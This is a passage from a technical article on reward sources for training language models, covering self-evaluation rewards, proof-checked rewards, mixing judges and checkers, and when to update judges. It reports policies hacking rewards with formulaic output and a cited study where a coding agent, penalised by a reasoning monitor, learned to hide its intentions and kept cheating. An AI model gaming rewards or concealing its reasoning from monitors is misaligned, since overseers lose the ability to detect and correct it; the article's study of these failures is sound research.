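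Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when true answers were the reward. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty assurances that the result was the only logical conclusion.

Averaging the policy's verdict with those of three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Including the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the training questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the answer was included for 10% of questions and declined only slightly when it was included for 1%.

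The calculation in the 1,000-answer example would suggest that 1% is far too little. The discrepancy may come from how the policy learns, though the experiment did not test this. Once the policy can fool the evaluator, almost every solution to an ordinary question gets a high score, so comparing them teaches the policy little. The reward is the log of the evaluator's probability, so solutions given 0.98 and 0.99 differ in reward by only 0.01. When the evaluator can see the true answer, a right solution might get 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, a difference in reward of 6.9. The 1% of questions with answers would then contribute about seven times as much to the comparisons as the other 99%.

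The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model on easy questions, where honest work already earned a high reward. On harder questions, a policy might learn to fool the evaluator long before it could solve them. The true answers also corrected the reward directly, so the experiment does not show that 1% would be enough to train a separate judge.

### Letting one source propose and another decide

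*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less resource-intensive source to decide what a more resource-intensive one should check. The method is for mathematics questions and updates only the policy.

1. The policy answers a question several times.
2. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
3. A system translates the question and the candidate into formal language and tries to prove the result in the proof checker Lean.
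4. If the proof succeeds, attempts that gave the candidate answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0.
5. If it doesn't, the candidate loses reward and the other answers share a substitute reward.

This takes one proof attempt per question instead of one per distinct answer. A popular wrong answer earns nothing extra unless the translation into formal language is also wrong.

A failed proof does not show that the candidate is wrong, because the translation may have failed or the proof search may have run out of time. Giving every attempt zero would leave GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, so Chen, Fu and colleagues use a fallback called ResZero. It penalises the candidate and rewards each remaining answer by how many of the other remaining attempts agree with it.

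Suppose eight attempts give the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once, and Lean fails to prove that 12 is correct. With the method's penalty setting at 1, each attempt that answered 12 gets a reward of −0.25, each that answered 15 gets 0.33, and the one that answered 20 gets 0. The rewards add up to zero. Penalizing the most common answer when its proof fails discourages false agreement, but the method rewards 15 without checking it. If 12 was right and the proof search failed, the policy learns to prefer a wrong answer.

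Chen, Fu and colleagues report that the method beat other label-free rewards on mathematics for three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and roughly matched training on true answers. The proof-checked part of the design would also suit a co-trained judge. One successful proof is enough to label every attempt at the question. When the proof fails, the developer can leave those attempts out of the judge's training, because the judge doesn't need a label for every question.

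### When the real mix differs from the planned one

Weights can go wrong without anyone changing them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gnani.AI, describes a mix of judge and checker that failed. The team had trained the judge on preferences labelled by another model, then kept it fixed while they updated the policy.

Training on the judge's scores alone improved coding and general knowledge, but the policy began to put short answers in full sentences, which lowered its scores by 24 to 38 points on tests that expect a phrase from a text. The researchers then had the judge score answers to 70% of the prompts and a program score answers to the other 30%, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

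The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. If all 16 get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the training software discards the group and draws another. The judge had to rank one answer above another, so its groups always survived. The checker gave only right or wrong. If the policy solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that all 16 answers get the same reward is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

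This is almost zero at p = 0.5 but 85% at p = 0.99. The policy nearly always solved or nearly always missed about 40% of the checkable questions, and the software discarded 35–49% of the checker's groups. The planned 70:30 mix became roughly 80:20. The extra sampling also made each step 2.27 times slower, and the researchers stopped after 30 steps. They had not noticed the problem because they were monitoring only the judge's prompts.

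This way of mixing failed, but a true 70:30 mix might have worked. If the software discards 42% of the checker's groups, the developer has to draw about 42% of the prompts from the checker for it to supply 30% of the groups that remain. Raj and colleagues recommend choosing questions of intermediate difficulty instead, which would cut the discards by more than 90%. They eventually recovered 81% of the lost ability without either reward, by training the policy to imitate the version from before the judge's training.

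Sources can also differ in the scale of their scores. Rentschler and Roberts rescaled two rewards to the same mean and spread before adding them, so that neither would dominate. One reward was an exact match with the true answer, and the other was the opinion of the evaluator, again the policy itself, on whether the supplied text supported the answer. Adding the second reward raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a test of following a text that contradicts common knowledge. Average accuracy on eight ordinary reading tests fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and nearly two-thirds of that loss came from one test, where accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 24.2%. Equal scales do not guarantee a good balance, so the developer should check how a weight affects each kind of question separately.

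### The cost of updating too rarely

Update intervals in the experiments range from every training step in *Cooper* to about once a week at Anthropic. No interval suits every run, because the right one depends on how much the policy changes between updates.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that advise an agent on how to improve its attempt. Early in training, the agent makes crude mistakes and benefits from general hints, but later its mistakes are subtler. The paper reports that a frozen critic's advice became less useful as the agent improved.

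In their method, ECHO, the critic and the policy both train in every round, while an external reward model supplies the scores. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁ after a critique, the critic earns

ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)],

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring η, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. The critic therefore keeps a reason to look for small flaws in good work.

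A 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary training across four tasks, including online shopping and web research. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the averages were 79.0 and 74.1. The ordinary runs had no critic, so these gains combine the effects of having a critic and updating it. ECHO's critic also gives advice rather than setting the reward, so it wastes effort if it goes stale, whereas a stale judge can train the policy toward the wrong behavior.

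In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the judge, a reward model, fixed and correct its scores with a list of penalties that changes as the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time to the list, and only for a habit it finds in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The system removes a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any more.

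| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until the list included a penalty for it, so the delay before a correction determines how common a habit becomes.

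Checking more often would not catch every habit sooner, because the sample is small. If a habit appears independently in 1% of responses, there is about a 4% chance of finding it under two prompts in a sample of 32. The chance rises to 47% if the habit appears in 5% of responses, and to 99% if it appears in 20%. The model that writes the penalties also has no access to the truth, so although it can detect a repeated word, it can't penalise a false claim that it wrongly classifies as true.

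### The cost of chasing the latest outputs

Frequent updates also have drawbacks. If each update uses 50 new labels, an acceptance rate estimated from them is typically off by up to 7 percentage points, and the judge may fit this noise. Pooling the labels from four updates halves the error, but the oldest labels then come from a policy several updates old. A judge trained only on recent answers can also stop detecting an old trick, which the policy can then use again.

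*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that would also suit a judge. Its system uses a changing list of criteria to improve an agent's instructions, tools and memory, without updating any model's parameters. When a failure stops appearing, the system makes its criterion dormant instead of deleting it, and can reactivate it if the failure returns. The system also ranks criteria by a cautious estimate of their usefulness, so that a few striking cases don't push a new criterion to the top.

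Repeatedly updating the judge eventually brings less benefit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training a reward model and a policy, with another reward model standing in for true preferences. Reward hacking decreased as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the hacking never disappeared. The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its original parameters each round, which discards exploits learned against the previous judge but also limits how far the policy can improve.

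Updating the judge can even make the problem harder to see. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge and policy that adapt only to each other may settle on a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". They cite Baker and colleagues, who used a second model as a monitor to look for signs of cheating in a coding agent's reasoning. When Baker's team made the monitor's findings part of the training reward, the agent learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. Wang and colleagues therefore call for outside labels or an opponent that searches for the judge's weaknesses. An opponent can find more of the judge's errors, but someone still needs a truth anchor to confirm that they are errors.

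Baldo and colleagues also found that retraining their reward model on the habits they had discovered did not prevent further hacking. This is a reason to expect new tricks after correcting the known ones, and to keep looking for them.

A developer can decide when to update the judge by tracking its false-positive rate instead of updating after a fixed number of steps. At regular points, the developer gets true labels for a sample of current answers and compares the judge's false-positive rate on them with the rate just after its last update. With 50 wrong answers in each sample, a rise from 20% to 40% is more than twice the standard error of the difference and justifies an update. If the rate is steady, the developer can save the new labels for later. Each update should include some older answers.

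### Keeping audit labels out of training

Labels that trigger an update are not audit labels, because they influence the run. The same is true of labels that a developer uses to choose a checkpoint, a weight or a stopping point. Keeping the versions that score well and dropping the others is a form of training, even though no algorithm computes a gradient from the labels. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that measures used to decide when to stop come under optimisation pressure like any other target.

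Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score can overstate a judge's accuracy by several points. Suppose a judge's true accuracy stays at 70% through 20 checkpoints, and the developer tests each one on 200 labelled answers. Each measurement is typically off by about 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 76% accurate. Testing every checkpoint on the same answers makes the errors more alike, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The "best" scores in the penalty experiment have this bias because Baldo and colleagues chose those checkpoints using the same benchmark they report. The scores after 200 steps don't depend on such a choice.

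Selection can also favour subtle errors. If the developer abandons every run in which the audit finds a problem, the remaining runs will include any with problems the audit can't detect.

The remedy is to divide the true labels into three sets. Chen, Yan and colleagues used one set of tasks to find weaknesses, another to decide whether to accept a change, and a third only for the final report. They accepted a change only if it raised the score on the second set by more than 0.05. The third set matters because the method that scores best on the tasks used for improvement may not score best on new ones. Among the rival methods they tested with one model, Meta-Harness had the highest average on the tasks used for improvement, at 60.7%, while a method called AHE had 60.1%. On the final tasks, AHE scored 49.2% and Meta-Harness 46.5%.

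With 1,000 true labels, a developer might use 600 to train the judge, 200 to make choices and 200 for the audit. The audit answers should be a random sample of the current policy's output, including answers on which all the sources agree. The developer therefore needs to reserve some of the labelling budget for new answers, because a fixed set of old answers is not enough. Once the developer changes anything in response to an audit, its labels should be counted among those used to make choices, and the next audit needs new ones.

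### Signals and their warning signs

| Signal | Best use | Typical failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Supplying most of the labels wherever a reliable checker exists | The judge learns the checker's mistakes or ignores the reasoning | The judge accepts solutions with a planted error in the middle and the right answer at the end |
| Planted errors | Providing wrong answers once the policy makes few of its own | The judge recognises the style of the model that planted them | Accuracy is high on planted errors but low on the policy's own mistakes |
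| Fresh human labels | Covering new kinds of answers that no program can check | The labellers share the judge's blind spot | Expert reviews find that the labellers accept a growing share of wrong answers |
| The judge's own verdicts | Making a mostly correct model more consistent in a short run | Confidence grows without accuracy | The pass rate rises but accuracy on audit labels doesn't |
| Debate wins | Training the debaters, not the judge | The judge becomes surer of whatever already persuades it | One side wins almost every debate, whether or not the answer is right |
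| Later, better-informed verdicts | Teaching a quick judge what a slow examination finds | Both verdicts miss the same flaws | Experts find errors in answers on which the quick and slow verdicts agree |
| Real-world outcomes | Judging forecasts and plans with clear results that arrive soon | Labels are out of date, leaked or missing for rejected plans | The judge does well on past events but worse on live ones |
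| Penalties written during training | Stopping obvious habits quickly | The policy moves to a habit that no penalty covers | The list keeps growing while accuracy on audit labels stays flat or falls |
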